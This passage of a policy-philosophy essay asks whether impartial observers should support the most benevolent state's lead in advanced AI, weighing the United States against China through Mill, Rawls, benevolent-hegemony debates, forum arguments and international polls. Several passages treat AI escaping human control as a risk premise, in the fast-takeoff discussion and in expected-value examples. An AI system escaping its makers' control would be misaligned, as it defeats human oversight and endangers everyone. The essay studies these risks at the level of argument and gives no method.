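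Bauschard also denies that model quality is the same as national power. A country whose model scores high on a benchmark still has to source minerals, build factories and train engineers to produce drones, and then get the drones to where the fighting is.

This criticism is fair to Amodei's passage on China but less fair to Anthropic's paper, which counts adoption as a separate front. The remaining dispute is mostly about time. Better models give a state power over its rivals only if it can turn them into something usable before the rivals catch up. A lead of six to nine months may be enough to matter for cyberattacks, which don't need factories. Chhabra gives this example, and Bauschard's own example of a serious strategic advantage is also a cyber one. The same lead is probably too short to build a fleet of drones. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will eventually automate the factories too,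 with robots building more robots. Model quality would then become national power after all, but the leader would need to stay ahead long enough to build the robots.

Scott Alexander raises a broader objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay written before GPT-5. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, and Karl Benz or Henry Ford the race for cars, but the balance of power didn't change, and all developed countries now have both technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a state either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, and a country two years behind will have slightly worse AI. The exception is a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead suddenly becomes enormous. But then nobody would have time to fix the AI's faults at one level before it reached the next, and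 its makers would almost certainly lose control of it. Alexander therefore thinks we should worry even more about safety in the cases where winning matters.

This argument works well against people who call AI an ordinary technology and still insist that America must win the race for it. It works less well against someone who expects progress to be very fast but not overnight. Alexander doubted that AI would improve itself in a feedback loop, because computing power would often be the limit. Amodei now reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build the next generation. If this continues for a year or two, a leader could get far ahead while people still had some time to test each model.

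Alexander also doubts that the leader's identity would matter much even if a takeoff went well. He argues that any ruler who wasn't a sadist would be rich enough to let everyone live as they liked, and would have no reason to put people in camps, since nobody could revolt. Abundance would probably remove many causes of conflict. But governments also punish people for their religion or opinions, and a ruler who cares about such things for their own sake might still care after becoming rich.

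A bigger lead also makes it harder to assume that the leading state will stay the same. Amadori and colleagues point out that a group in control of superintelligent AI could escape political checks and balances, and that a state might win the race and then become unstable. Bauschard notices a related tension in Amodei's essay. Amodei describes AI that might escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes AI that obediently serves existing governments when he discusses China.

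A decisive strategic advantage would make the stakes enormous, but it would also make today's judgments about governments least reliable. A supporter could rely on more moderate cases, such as an advantage in cyberattack and surveillance that lasts a few years. The stakes in those cases are smaller, so I think they justify only smaller sacrifices for the sake of the lead.

### Whether shared control is a better option

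People who defend premise 6 usually argue that shared control is unlikely. They also need to show that backing one side doesn't make shared control less likely, or that backing one side is worth doing even if it does. Depositors who withdraw all their money because they expect a bank to fail may be right that it will, but if enough of them do this, their withdrawals cause the failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that shared control is worth 100, the better state's lead 70 and the rival's lead 20.

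| Situation | Shared control | Better state leads | Rival leads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slim hope of shared control, no backing | 10% | 45% | 45% | 50.5 |
| Slim hope, with backing | 4% | 65% | 31% | 55.7 |
| Moderate hope of shared control, no backing | 30% | 35% | 35% | 61.5 |
| Moderate hope, with backing | 10% | 60% | 30% | 58.0 |

Shared control is unlikely in every row. Backing the most benevolent state improves the outlook if it cuts the chance of shared control from 10 percent to 4 percent, but worsens it if the cut is from 30 percent to 10 percent.

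There are good reasons to think the chance is low. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a state that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He argued that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is much more favourable to cooperation, but it concedes that states might not accept the monitoring a moratorium would need. It also expects that better algorithms will, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

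However, a state that agrees to stop isn't necessarily making a sacrifice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. In the extreme case, a government that was sure to lose control of whatever it built would gain nothing by building it first. Someone who supports the most benevolent state's lead has to rule out a moratorium as well as shared control.

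Events in 2026 give some evidence about the effect of backing one state's lead. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written with Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment, Zhuang (2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of AI companies all said in June and July that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the Chinese government made no official statement in response. Amodei's September essay proposed both a slowdown and tighter export controls on China. Within days, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the commerce ministry took it as proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts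 that China's cooperation is needed while trying to slow China down.

The comparison is imperfect, since Amodei's essay may have attracted more attention. But Zhuang found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China and hardly about slowing down, which suggests that the containment measures and the language around them provoked much of it. Outside the government, the usual reaction was scepticism about Amodei's motives or the plan's feasibility, and some influential people in Chinese AI policy were interested in a slowdown.

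The quarrel did not end all cooperation. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in November but insisted on keeping the export controls. A hotline is much less than shared control, but it shows that some cooperation can survive attempts to hold China back.

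A supporter might go further and say that backing the most benevolent state's lead makes an agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead, and Aschenbrenner expected adversaries to negotiate once they knew they couldn't win. This is plausible for an agreement on safety rules but much less so for shared control, because the leading state would have to give up its advantage just after securing it. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China won't start a preventive war and that the United States will care about a safety regime once it is ahead. They also warn that although China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

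Premise 6 could be true for some ways of backing a state and false for others. Denying chips to China is an open attempt to hold it back, and Chinese officials treat it as one. Improving security at American laboratories also protects the lead, but probably provokes China much less. A supporter who thinks shared control would be the best outcome should begin with the kinds of backing that keep shared control possible, and should want much stronger evidence before supporting other kinds.

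## What it would mean for a state to be benevolent

A state's benevolence depends on what it would do if nothing forced it to behave well. This is hard to judge because everything we know about how states behave comes from states that rivals, allies and voters could restrain, and a large enough AI lead might free a state from those restraints.

### Motives, conduct or institutions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes beneficence, meaning actions or rules that aim to benefit others, from benevolence, the disposition to act that way. A government that sends vaccines abroad purely to win votes at the United Nations is doing something beneficial without being benevolent. The vaccines protect children equally well whatever the motive, so it isn't obvious why an impartial supporter should care about it.

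A state has thousands of officials with mixed motives, and ministers who mean well can do enormous harm, so good motives aren't enough to make a state benevolent. Good conduct is a better standard for this argument, because a state affects people everywhere through what it does. But a record of good conduct only shows how a state behaved under the pressures it faced at the time.

In *Restating the claims*, a summary of his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an honest person tells the truth and would still have told it if circumstances had been different, for instance if a lie had become profitable. A fair-weather friend may do you the same favours as a real friend until helping you becomes inconvenient. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists kindness among the virtues that Pettit treats this way. By analogy, a benevolent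 state treats people well across a range of situations, and the situation that matters most to the argument is one in which it is far ahead in advanced AI.

Pettit excuses someone who fails to help because they were prevented or had lost the ability. An impartial supporter can't excuse a state in the same way, since its failures would hurt people whether or not anyone was to blame. Competence therefore has to count as part of a state's benevolence, although we wouldn't usually call a clumsy person less kind.

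Pettit also thinks that when a benefit depends on another person's will, we want it to be secure and not merely probable. Vaccination makes illness less likely, which is all we can ask when dealing with a virus, but we want the law to protect us even from neighbours who wish us well. A supporter choosing between two states usually has to settle for a probable benefit, but the people who would live under the leading state's power may reasonably want a secure one.

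Institutions make a state's good conduct more than luck. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, a theory of how just societies should treat other societies, holds that constitutional democracies stay at peace with one another because they have no cause for war, not because their citizens are unusually good. The monarchies of early modern Europe fought for territory, religion and glory because their internal structure made them aggressive. If Rawls is right, someone assessing a state should spend less time on its president's character and more on its courts, elections and legislature. Rawls admits that so-called liberal societies sometimes fight for wealth or power, but replies that this only shows they may act wrongly. That reply protects his ideal of a liberal society, but someone supporting an actual state needs to know how often it acts wrongly.

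The argument depends on a state behaving well once it has a large lead. Institutions are usually the best evidence of how it would behave, because they outlast the people who run them. But a large lead could also weaken those institutions. Anthropic points out that repression has always required many people and that AI can replace them, and this applies to democracies too. A court order restrains a president partly because officials refuse to violate it, and AI systems that replaced those officials might not refuse.

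### What a benevolent state would do

A benevolent state need not spend as much on each foreigner as on each citizen. Goodin's lifeguard model allows governments to look after their own people first, provided they don't harm outsiders. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt 2026) describes a hegemon, a state with far more power than those around it, that fails even this standard. A predatory hegemon prefers a deal in which it gains and its partner loses to one in which both gain but its partner gains more, even if both would be better off under the second deal.

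Suppose one deal gives the leading state 2 and its partner −1, and another gives the leader 3 and the partner 6. The predatory state takes the first. An ordinarily selfish state takes the second because it gains more, so a state can avoid predation without being kind to anyone. If the second deal gave the leader only 1, a state that still chose it would be giving something up for foreigners. Walt's "benign" hegemon might do that for an ally, because it thinks its own security and wealth depend on its partners' prosperity, but it has no such reason to help a poor country with no strategic value. A benevolent state would also have to care about the rival's citizens, who did not choose the contest. The policy stated in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) falls well short of this, since it says other countries' affairs matter to America only if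 they directly threaten its interests.

People who don't exist yet can't vote, trade or retaliate, so they depend even more than foreigners do on a state's willingness to consider them. A government with a decisive strategic advantage might decide who owns the most powerful AI systems and which values those systems promote, and might make those decisions very hard to reverse. Even if it were generous to everyone alive today, it could do great harm to future people by making one generation's mistakes permanent.

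The definition mentions only people, but some impartialists would extend it to other beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists policies to improve animal welfare as a common example of beneficence, and explains that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill judged actions by the happiness of all beings. If animals count, a state that used AI to make factory farming cheaper could cancel out much of the good it did for humans. Mistreating digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own, could do the same if any exist, because a state with enough chips could run vast numbers of them. These possibilities affect the ranking only if the candidate states would act differently from one another. A supporter who can't tell whether they would might at least prefer a state in which people are free to campaign on these issues.

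People who share a state's aims can easily overlook whether it is competent. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2006) wrote in *After Neoconservatism* that many European critics of the Iraq war mainly thought the United States had not shown why an invasion was needed and did not know how to build a democracy in Iraq, and were less concerned about the lack of United Nations approval. American intelligence about Iraq's weapons was badly wrong, and the Pentagon planned to cut its forces to about 25,000 troops by the end of the first summer. With powerful AI, a state needs to be cautious as well as competent. A very capable government might understand that a new system has a 5 percent chance of escaping control and switch it on anyway.

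A state's restraint matters most once no rival can resist it. In the 2026 Brookings podcast *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, the historian Robert Kagan says that as rising powers grow, "their sense of justice and entitlement also changes". He includes the United States, which began to want to reshape things abroad as its power grew in the late nineteenth century. If this is a general tendency, a government that sincerely promises restraint today could feel entitled to more in ten years. Its reasons for restraint also matter. The White House strategy rejects global domination for the United States, but mostly on the grounds that it was unaffordable and bad for Americans. A state that refrains from dominating others because of the expense may no longer refrain if AI makes domination cheap.

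Good government also has to last. If each four-year term carries a 10 percent chance of bringing in a government that would abuse the lead, the chance of at least one such government over seven terms, or 28 years, is 52 percent. An ordinary country can survive a bad government and vote it out, but a bad government with a decisive strategic advantage might not allow another vote.

Making the first government's policies permanent would be a mistake, because that government will be wrong about some things. Concern for everyone should persist, and so should the means of correcting errors, including errors that only foreigners notice. Fukuyama complained that the United States wanted to judge other countries but would not let bodies such as the International Criminal Court question its own conduct. A benevolent state would also be willing to hand its advantage to a system of shared control once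 one can work, and would help to build one in the meantime. Giving up its advantage sooner would be reckless if a worse state were waiting to take over.

### Three difficult candidates

A state with fair courts, good hospitals, a free press and no interest in anyone beyond its borders does not meet the definition of benevolence. With a small AI lead, it might still be a tolerable leader, since it would mostly leave other people alone. With a very large lead, its indifference would become dangerous. Even without malice, it could automate the industries that poor countries live on and compensate no one, or take most of the world's energy for its data centres. Its free press would at least let some citizens argue for treating foreigners better, so kindness at home is some evidence, though weak, of how a state might come to behave abroad.

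Suppose a reckless state sincerely wants to share the benefits of AI with everyone. Its success would be worth 100, but it has a 40 percent chance of losing control of its systems, which would be worth 0. A more selfish and careful state has a 5 percent chance of losing control, and its success would be worth 70. The expected values are 60 for the first state and 66.5 for the second. The first state is more benevolent in the ordinary sense, but impartialists have more reason to want the second to lead. The phrase "most benevolent state" can therefore mislead, because a supporter should look for the state whose lead has the highest expected value.

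The hardest case to classify is a state that behaves well only because rivals check it. Walt thinks this was partly true of the United States. During the Cold War it treated its close allies in Europe and Asia benevolently because it thought their well-being was essential to containing the Soviet Union. It helped them recover economically, mostly followed shared rules, and gave weaker states a voice. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no powerful opponents and became "a rather careless and willful hegemon" that gave little thought to other states' concerns and started costly wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

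One country's history can't establish that rivalry was the cause. Fukuyama partly blames the way the Cold War ended, which persuaded some Americans that dictatorships everywhere would collapse with a small push. Walt also says that the officials of this period still thought a liberal world order would be good for the world, so they still had good intentions. But if a state's good behaviour does depend on having a rival, helping it get far ahead would remove the reason it behaved well. An impartial supporter might want such a state to be slightly ahead but never far ahead.

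### Mill's good despot and Rawls's benevolent absolutism

People in nineteenth-century Britain often said that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if only one could be sure of a good despot. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), calls this "a radical and most pernicious misconception". He first points out that the despot would need to be all-seeing as well as good. He would need accurate knowledge of every branch of government in every district, and enough time to act on it in a 24-hour day. Otherwise he would have to pick out, from the whole population, honest and able people to do this work for him. AI weakens this part of Mill's case, because AI systems could read every report from every district. But Mill grants the despot all these powers for the sake of argument.

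Under a good despot, Mill says, one superhuman mind would manage the affairs of a "mentally passive people". Few of us will think hard about public questions if our thoughts will have no effect. Mill expects people to retreat into business and private amusement, and to care less about one another, because we learn to care about our country by doing things for it. Even good laws would fail to achieve what he considers the main purpose of government, which is to improve the people themselves.

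Mill then considers a despot who permits newspapers, local self-government and an elected council while keeping the final say. Sooner or later, public opinion will turn against him on something. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he must either crush the opposition or enter a lasting conflict with his people, which Mill thinks only the people can win. That conclusion is less certain now than it was in 1861, because a government that could use AI to watch everyone and enforce its orders without soldiers might keep such a conflict going indefinitely.

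A state with a decisive strategic advantage would probably leave some decisions to other countries, so the French could still elect their mayors. But it would make the largest decisions itself, such as what to do with superintelligent AI and who should benefit from it. If Mill is right, people elsewhere would gradually lose the habit of thinking about such questions and the ability to do it well. An impartial supporter should count this as a harm to those people, though how much it counts depends on one's view of what is good for people. Godwin, who valued private judgment highly, would have given it great weight.

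Mill overstates the case when he says that a good despotism does more harm than a bad one in a country at all advanced in civilisation. He argues that mild rule drains people of the energy to resist, and that nearly two generations of gentle despotism, beginning with Augustus, left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. It is hard to believe that the Romans would have been better off if Augustus had terrorised them, but the example is still a good reason to worry about who succeeds a benevolent ruler. Mill also observes that people who enjoy liberty under a despot hold it "on sufferance", since the despot can take it back, just as a kindly master can withdraw the freedom he allows a slave.

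Mill makes one exception, for extreme emergencies, when a free nation may accept a temporary dictator who, like Solon or Pittacus, uses all of his power to remove obstacles to the people's freedom. A leading state could try to fit this description by using its advantage to set up shared control and then giving that advantage up. But unlike the nations Mill had in mind, the rest of the world would not have chosen its dictator. Mill concludes the chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, by arguing that nothing less is ultimately desirable than a share for everyone in the sovereign power of the state.

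Rawls gives a milder verdict on benevolent absolutisms, his term for societies that honour human rights but deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions. He thinks they have a right to defend themselves, as does any society that honours human rights and isn't aggressive, but he does not count them as well-ordered. *Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, explains why. Social cooperation requires people to give each other reasons as well as benefits, and in these societies only the rulers' reasons count, however kindly they use their power.

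Rawls uses "benevolent absolutism" for a society whose government respects its people's rights but gives them no meaningful role in political decisions. His only requirement about outsiders is that it leave them in peace, so it needn't want to do anything for the rest of the world. Even a thoroughly democratic state could treat foreigners as a benevolent absolutism treats its subjects, by respecting their rights but deciding their future without them. When people cite a country's elections as evidence of its benevolence, they are citing a protection that most of the people under its influence wouldn't have, because they couldn't vote there.

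### Benevolent hegemony

American foreign-policy writers had a similar argument in the 1990s. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, Kristol and Kagan (1996) proposed that the United States aim for "benevolent global hegemony" and keep its predominance for as long as possible. They thought American power was the only reliable defence against a breakdown of peace. Their evidence came from the previous six months, when American warships had helped deter China from attacking Taiwan, 20,000 American troops had gone to the former Yugoslavia to carry out a peace agreement, and the United States had helped prevent a coup in Paraguay. They also wrote that America's allies worried more about American withdrawal than about American domination.

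Kristol and Kagan believed that America's moral goals and its fundamental interests are "almost always in harmony". If so, its benevolence is very hard to test, because a state that never has to choose between its own interests and other people's will look the same whether or not it cares about them. Winston Churchill had similarly said that the fortunes of the British Empire were inseparable from those of the world. Rawls mentions this in a footnote on the historian E. H. Carr, who criticised powerful politicians for assuming that everyone's interests coincide. Kristol and Kagan's wish to preserve American hegemony indefinitely also conflicts with readiness to give up power.

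FPRI's *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997) allowed that Kristol and Kagan's crusade might be right, and mainly objected to their claim that Ronald Reagan would have approved of it. The Quincy Institute's *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory* (2022) was much harsher, and treated Kagan's "hegemony" as a polite word for empire, with little regard for who bears the burden.

Fukuyama, who had long moved in the same circles as Kristol and Kagan, wrote the most useful criticism. He didn't think it absurd that the United States might be more benevolent than most hegemons. But the policy assumed that America could be trusted to do things other countries could not, because it was more virtuous. After 2001 it claimed a right to attack emerging threats first, but it would have objected if Russia, China or India had claimed the same right. Fukuyama also doubted that Americans would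 keep paying for projects abroad that did not clearly benefit them. An impartial supporter has to take both points seriously, because foreigners can't be expected to trust a virtue they aren't allowed to examine, and voters may withdraw the money and patience that a benevolent policy needs.

In their later essay *The Present Danger*, Kagan and Kristol answered critics who blamed foreign resentment on American arrogance. They said the main cause was American power itself, so a more restrained policy would not end the resentment. This may well be true, but it is awkward for defenders of benevolent hegemony. If people resent the power and not just its misuse, many of them would still have a complaint even if the leading state behaved perfectly.

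Robert Kagan helped propose benevolent hegemony thirty years ago, and now thinks the United States has abandoned it. In *America vs. the World*, Kagan (2026) writes that America's allies bet after 1945 that the United States would defend them and would not use its enormous strength to enrich itself at their expense. He thinks they were right on both counts for about 80 years, and that the American order is now ending because the United States no longer wants to sustain it, not because it lacks the means. In the July podcast he called anyone who expects American policy to snap back in 2029 "deluded".

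Kagan's account of those 80 years is rosier than many people would accept. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who said in January that the strongest powers had always exempted themselves from the rules "when convenient". He also agreed that American hegemony had helped to provide public goods such as open sea lanes. But even Kagan, the leading advocate of benevolent hegemony, thinks that it ended by choice, so a supporter should be very reluctant to assume that any state's present intentions will last as long as its AI lead might.

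### Most benevolent and benevolent enough

The most benevolent of several bad states may still be dangerous. If three people with no medical training offer to remove your appendix, one of them is presumably the best surgeon, but you should probably refuse them all. That depends on the alternative, though. If your appendix is about to burst and you can't reach a hospital, you might accept the best of them.

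A state is benevolent enough to hold a lead of a given size if the world would be better off with that state holding it than with no state having such a lead. This depends on how much power the state would get. The world might benefit if a fairly decent government had a one-year lead in medical AI, but be much worse off if the same government had a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose that a decisive advantage is worth 30 to the world if the better state gets it and 10 if its rival does, and that a world in which neither gets one is worth 50. The better state is then the most benevolent, but its dominance is still worse than having no dominant state. If one of the two is certain to get the advantage, it should be the better state. If there might be no dominant state, backing the better state can do harm as well as good. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the rival to the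 better state gains 0.2, and each point that moves from "neither" to the better state loses 0.2. With these numbers, a supporter should back the better state only if more of its added chance of winning would come from the rival's chance than from the chance that neither dominates.

Even whether one state is more benevolent than another can depend on how much each requirement matters. Suppose we score two imaginary states out of 10 on three requirements, and two people who care equally about everyone weight the requirements differently.

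| | Concern for foreigners | Caution with technology | Readiness to give up power | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A's scores | 8 | 4 | 6 | |
| State B's scores | 5 | 8 | 5 | |
| First person's weights | 50% | 20% | 30% | A 6.6, B 5.6 |
| Second person's weights | 20% | 50% | 30% | A 5.4, B 6.5 |

The first person prefers State A and the second prefers State B, although they agree on every fact about both states. They might disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and therefore about how much caution matters. They may also disagree about values, which more evidence about the two governments would not settle.

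Adding up scores also lets a state offset a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. That is reasonable for some requirements but not all, because a state that loses control of its AI can't make up for it by being generous. One remedy is to set a minimum for each requirement. If the minimum is 5, State A fails on caution even for the first person, who rates it higher overall, while State B just passes.

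Small differences in the weights can also change the ranking. If readiness to give up power keeps 30 percent of the weight, the two states tie when concern for foreigners gets about 36 percent and caution gets the rest. So someone who can't decide whether concern for foreigners deserves 30 or 40 percent can't say which state to back, however much they know about the two governments.

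## Comparing the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China does well on every requirement of benevolence. People who compare them impartially often agree on most of the facts but rank the two differently because they worry about different things.

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether anyone had justified the usual assumption that the American government (USG) would do better with advanced AI than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, wanted to know how non-citizens would live under each system. Nearly four in five people are citizens of neither country, so an impartial comparison should give their prospects most of the weight.

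### Openness to moral change

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers one of the fuller answers. OscarD, who isn't American, first asks whether a preference for the United States just comes from having more American friends. The essay then plays down several common complaints about the Chinese Communist Party. OscarD argues that if trillions of people will live in the future, the persecution of minorities in this century will be a tiny part of the total across all lives. Censorship might ease once AI had made the party impossible to overthrow, since it would have less to fear from dissidents. Superintelligent planners could probably avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward. OscarD therefore tentatively expects that people in a future led by the party would be fairly well off on average.

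OscarD thinks such a future would mainly lack moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and OscarD's impression is that most of these changes began in the West. We are probably still wrong about some important things, and a society where people can argue and change course is more likely to discover them. Over a very long future, the difference between a pretty good society and an excellent one could be enormous. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is far more open, so the problem seems to be the party's rule rather than Chinese values.

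This argument gives most weight to whether a state can correct its mistakes. It gives too little to persecution, which OscarD treats only as an amount of suffering in a very large sum. The treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans is also evidence of what the party does to people it distrusts and has in its power. With a decisive strategic advantage, the party would have nearly everyone in its power. (This makes OscarD's conclusion stronger.)

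The claim about moral progress is easier to dispute. One reader replied that belief in eternal punishment, a view sharply opposed to OscarD's own ethics, is also more common in the West. Another pointed out that the outlook of China's leaders has changed drastically several times in the past century, so we shouldn't assume the current one is permanent. OscarD also admits that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything. On balance, the argument gives a reason to prefer an American lead, but only if the United States stays open after it gets far ahead.

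Replies to Tomás B. disagreed about which state would share the wealth that AI creates. One argued that the gains from American productivity have gone mostly to the very rich for about 50 years, and that the Chinese Communist Party controls its capitalists better. Another answered that Xi Jinping opposes "welfarism", and that American voters can change direction every four years. Both were mainly discussing how each state treats its own citizens, which is only weak evidence of what it would do for people in other countries.

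### Willingness to stop a dangerous AI

Some people care more about whether a state would stop AI that was escaping control than about what it would do with obedient AI. The forum post *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* asks why existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) would be greater if China won. Its author expects that governments will at some point have to shut down profitable and popular AI projects, and is not confident that the United States would do it. One commenter replied that, in their experience, people who fear a Chinese lead mostly worry that the long-run future would be less valuable, not that AI would be more likely to take over.

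The party might act sooner because it has spent decades preventing anyone else in China from becoming powerful enough to challenge it, and a superintelligent AI it couldn't control would be its most dangerous challenger yet. This argument doesn't require a high opinion of the party, because the more its leaders care about staying in power, the more willing they should be to switch off an AI that might replace them.

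China has already accepted slower AI progress for other goals. It has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to build up its own chip industry, even though Washington lifted its ban on selling them and Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. Chinese courts have also protected workers whose employers tried to replace them with AI. These decisions show that the Communist Party doesn't put speed above everything else, but not that it would stop a dangerous system. A stronger chip industry might also help China go faster later.

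The party would also have to find out about the danger in time. In authoritarian systems, officials often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl, and an engineer who went to the press would probably be punished. A reply to Tomás B. cites the party's suppression of information about Covid's origins as a reason to expect the world to hear less about near misses in China. In another reply, a commenter asks where to find Chinese equivalents of the independent groups that test American models, or Chinese employees who have resigned over safety. A third reply cites a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss these risks, sometimes including extinction, though less prominently than Americans do.

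OscarD thinks a Chinese lead would make it harder to keep AI under control, partly because most research on the problem has come from the West. OscarD also expects any Chinese lead would be narrow, since the United States is ahead now, and that both countries would then race recklessly. The United States could get a large lead and use some of it to slow down, though OscarD isn't sure it would.

The self-interest that makes the Chinese Communist Party cautious about AI also makes it very unlikely to give up power. The party would have good reason to shut down an AI that threatened it, but almost none to shut down an obedient one that helped it control everyone else. So a supporter who thinks we will probably lose control of superintelligent AI might see little difference between the two states, or even prefer China. A supporter who expects AI to do as it is told has a stronger reason to prefer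 the United States.

Some opponents of racing think this comparison is beside the point, because even the more benevolent state could cause a catastrophe by trying to win. They argue that even if American superintelligence were certain to be safe and in good hands, China's leaders might launch a nuclear attack before it was finished, because they couldn't count on surviving once it was.

### What a Chinese lead would change

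A Chinese lead in advanced AI could pose several dangers, which people who warn about it often fail to distinguish. China might conquer or control other countries, become so rich and admired that other governments copy its system, or use AI to make the Communist Party's rule at home permanent. Permanent party rule would be terrible for many of the 1.4 billion people in China, who count as much as anyone else, but an American lead wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The party could still buy or build good enough surveillance systems a year later, unless the United States used its lead to overthrow the Chinese government, which would be enormously dangerous.

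One reply to Tomás B. argues that a more realistic choice is whether China gets advanced AI three to six months after the United States or six to 12 months after, since people rarely get to choose which of the two countries has it. The difference between these outcomes may be much smaller than the difference between an American-led century and a Chinese-led one, unless a few extra months are enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

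The two states' recent use of force doesn't settle the matter either. China last fought a major war in 1979, while the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. But China has been much less able to fight far from home, so its restraint may partly reflect weakness, and we can't tell how much of that restraint would last if China gained a large lead in AI. Older imperial history is even weaker evidence, because both countries' governments and aims have changed so much since.

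### What people in other countries think

People outside both countries have a lot at stake and are less likely to favour either one as their own. The most direct evidence of their views on AI comes from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and a sample of Americans in early 2025. Across 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

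Trust varied widely around these medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI, while most Europeans did not. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, and at least half also trusted the United States. Only 7 percent of Japanese adults trusted China. Americans were about as likely to trust the European Union (43 percent) as their own country (44 percent).

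In general surveys, people now rate China more favourably than the United States. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May. In 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while China's rose from 32 to 46 percent. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports a similar reversal in Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries. In 45 percent of those countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power's leadership.

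| Survey | What people judged | United States | China | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries, 2025 | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | 37% | 27% | EU 53% |
| Ray and colleagues, 130+ countries, 2025 | Approve of its leadership | 31% | 36% | Germany 48% |
| Schulman and colleagues, 20 countries, 2026 | Have a favourable view of it | 36% | 46% | |
| Schulman and colleagues, 36 countries, 2026 | Say it respects its own people's freedoms | 39% | 26% | |
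| Schulman and colleagues, 17 middle-income countries, 2026 | Say it interferes in other countries' affairs | 75% | 45% | |

The answers about freedom and interference concern different requirements of benevolence. More people think the United States respects its own citizens' freedoms, but people in middle-income countries are more likely to think that China leaves other countries alone and considers the interests of countries like theirs. In South Africa, 64 percent said that China considers these interests, and 42 percent said that the United States does. Someone who cares mainly about how a state treats foreigners therefore can't assume that foreigners would choose the freer country.

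Neighbours may know more than most people about how a great power treats weaker countries, and in several cases they seem to think worse of the nearby power. India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea all prefer the United States to China, while Canada and Mexico prefer China to the United States. Pakistan is an exception, since it borders China and strongly prefers it. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry about whether either state would use a much larger advantage kindly.

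Much of this probably reflects people's general feelings about the two countries. According to Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026), tensions between the Trump administration and American allies explain part of the shift. In Mexico, 35 percent of people say the Chinese government respects its own people's freedoms, and only 20 percent say the same of the American government. What Mexicans know about Chinese censorship can hardly explain that result. Answers about AI also follow people's general opinion of a country. In Turkey, 57 percent of people who like the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who don't. Pew asked about AI in early 2025, so the American figure would probably be lower now.

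Some people also answer from poor information. On the Democracy Perception Index, which rates countries from −100 to +100, the United States scored −16 in 2026, down from +22 two years earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026). China scored +7 and Russia −11. Democracy Without Borders, commenting on the survey, warns that favourable answers in countries with restricted media may reflect what the state lets people hear.

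People in free countries can also be badly wrong about AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. In 11 countries, a clear majority thought China had overtaken the United States in AI, although American models are still ahead by several months. People said they trusted their own country's models most, then Japan's, with America's just behind. China's models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

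These surveys don't show which state would use a lead better, since nobody has lived under either state when it had a decisive strategic advantage. But they give some reason to doubt that an American lead would obviously be better for people everywhere, because if it were, we would expect more of those people to think so.

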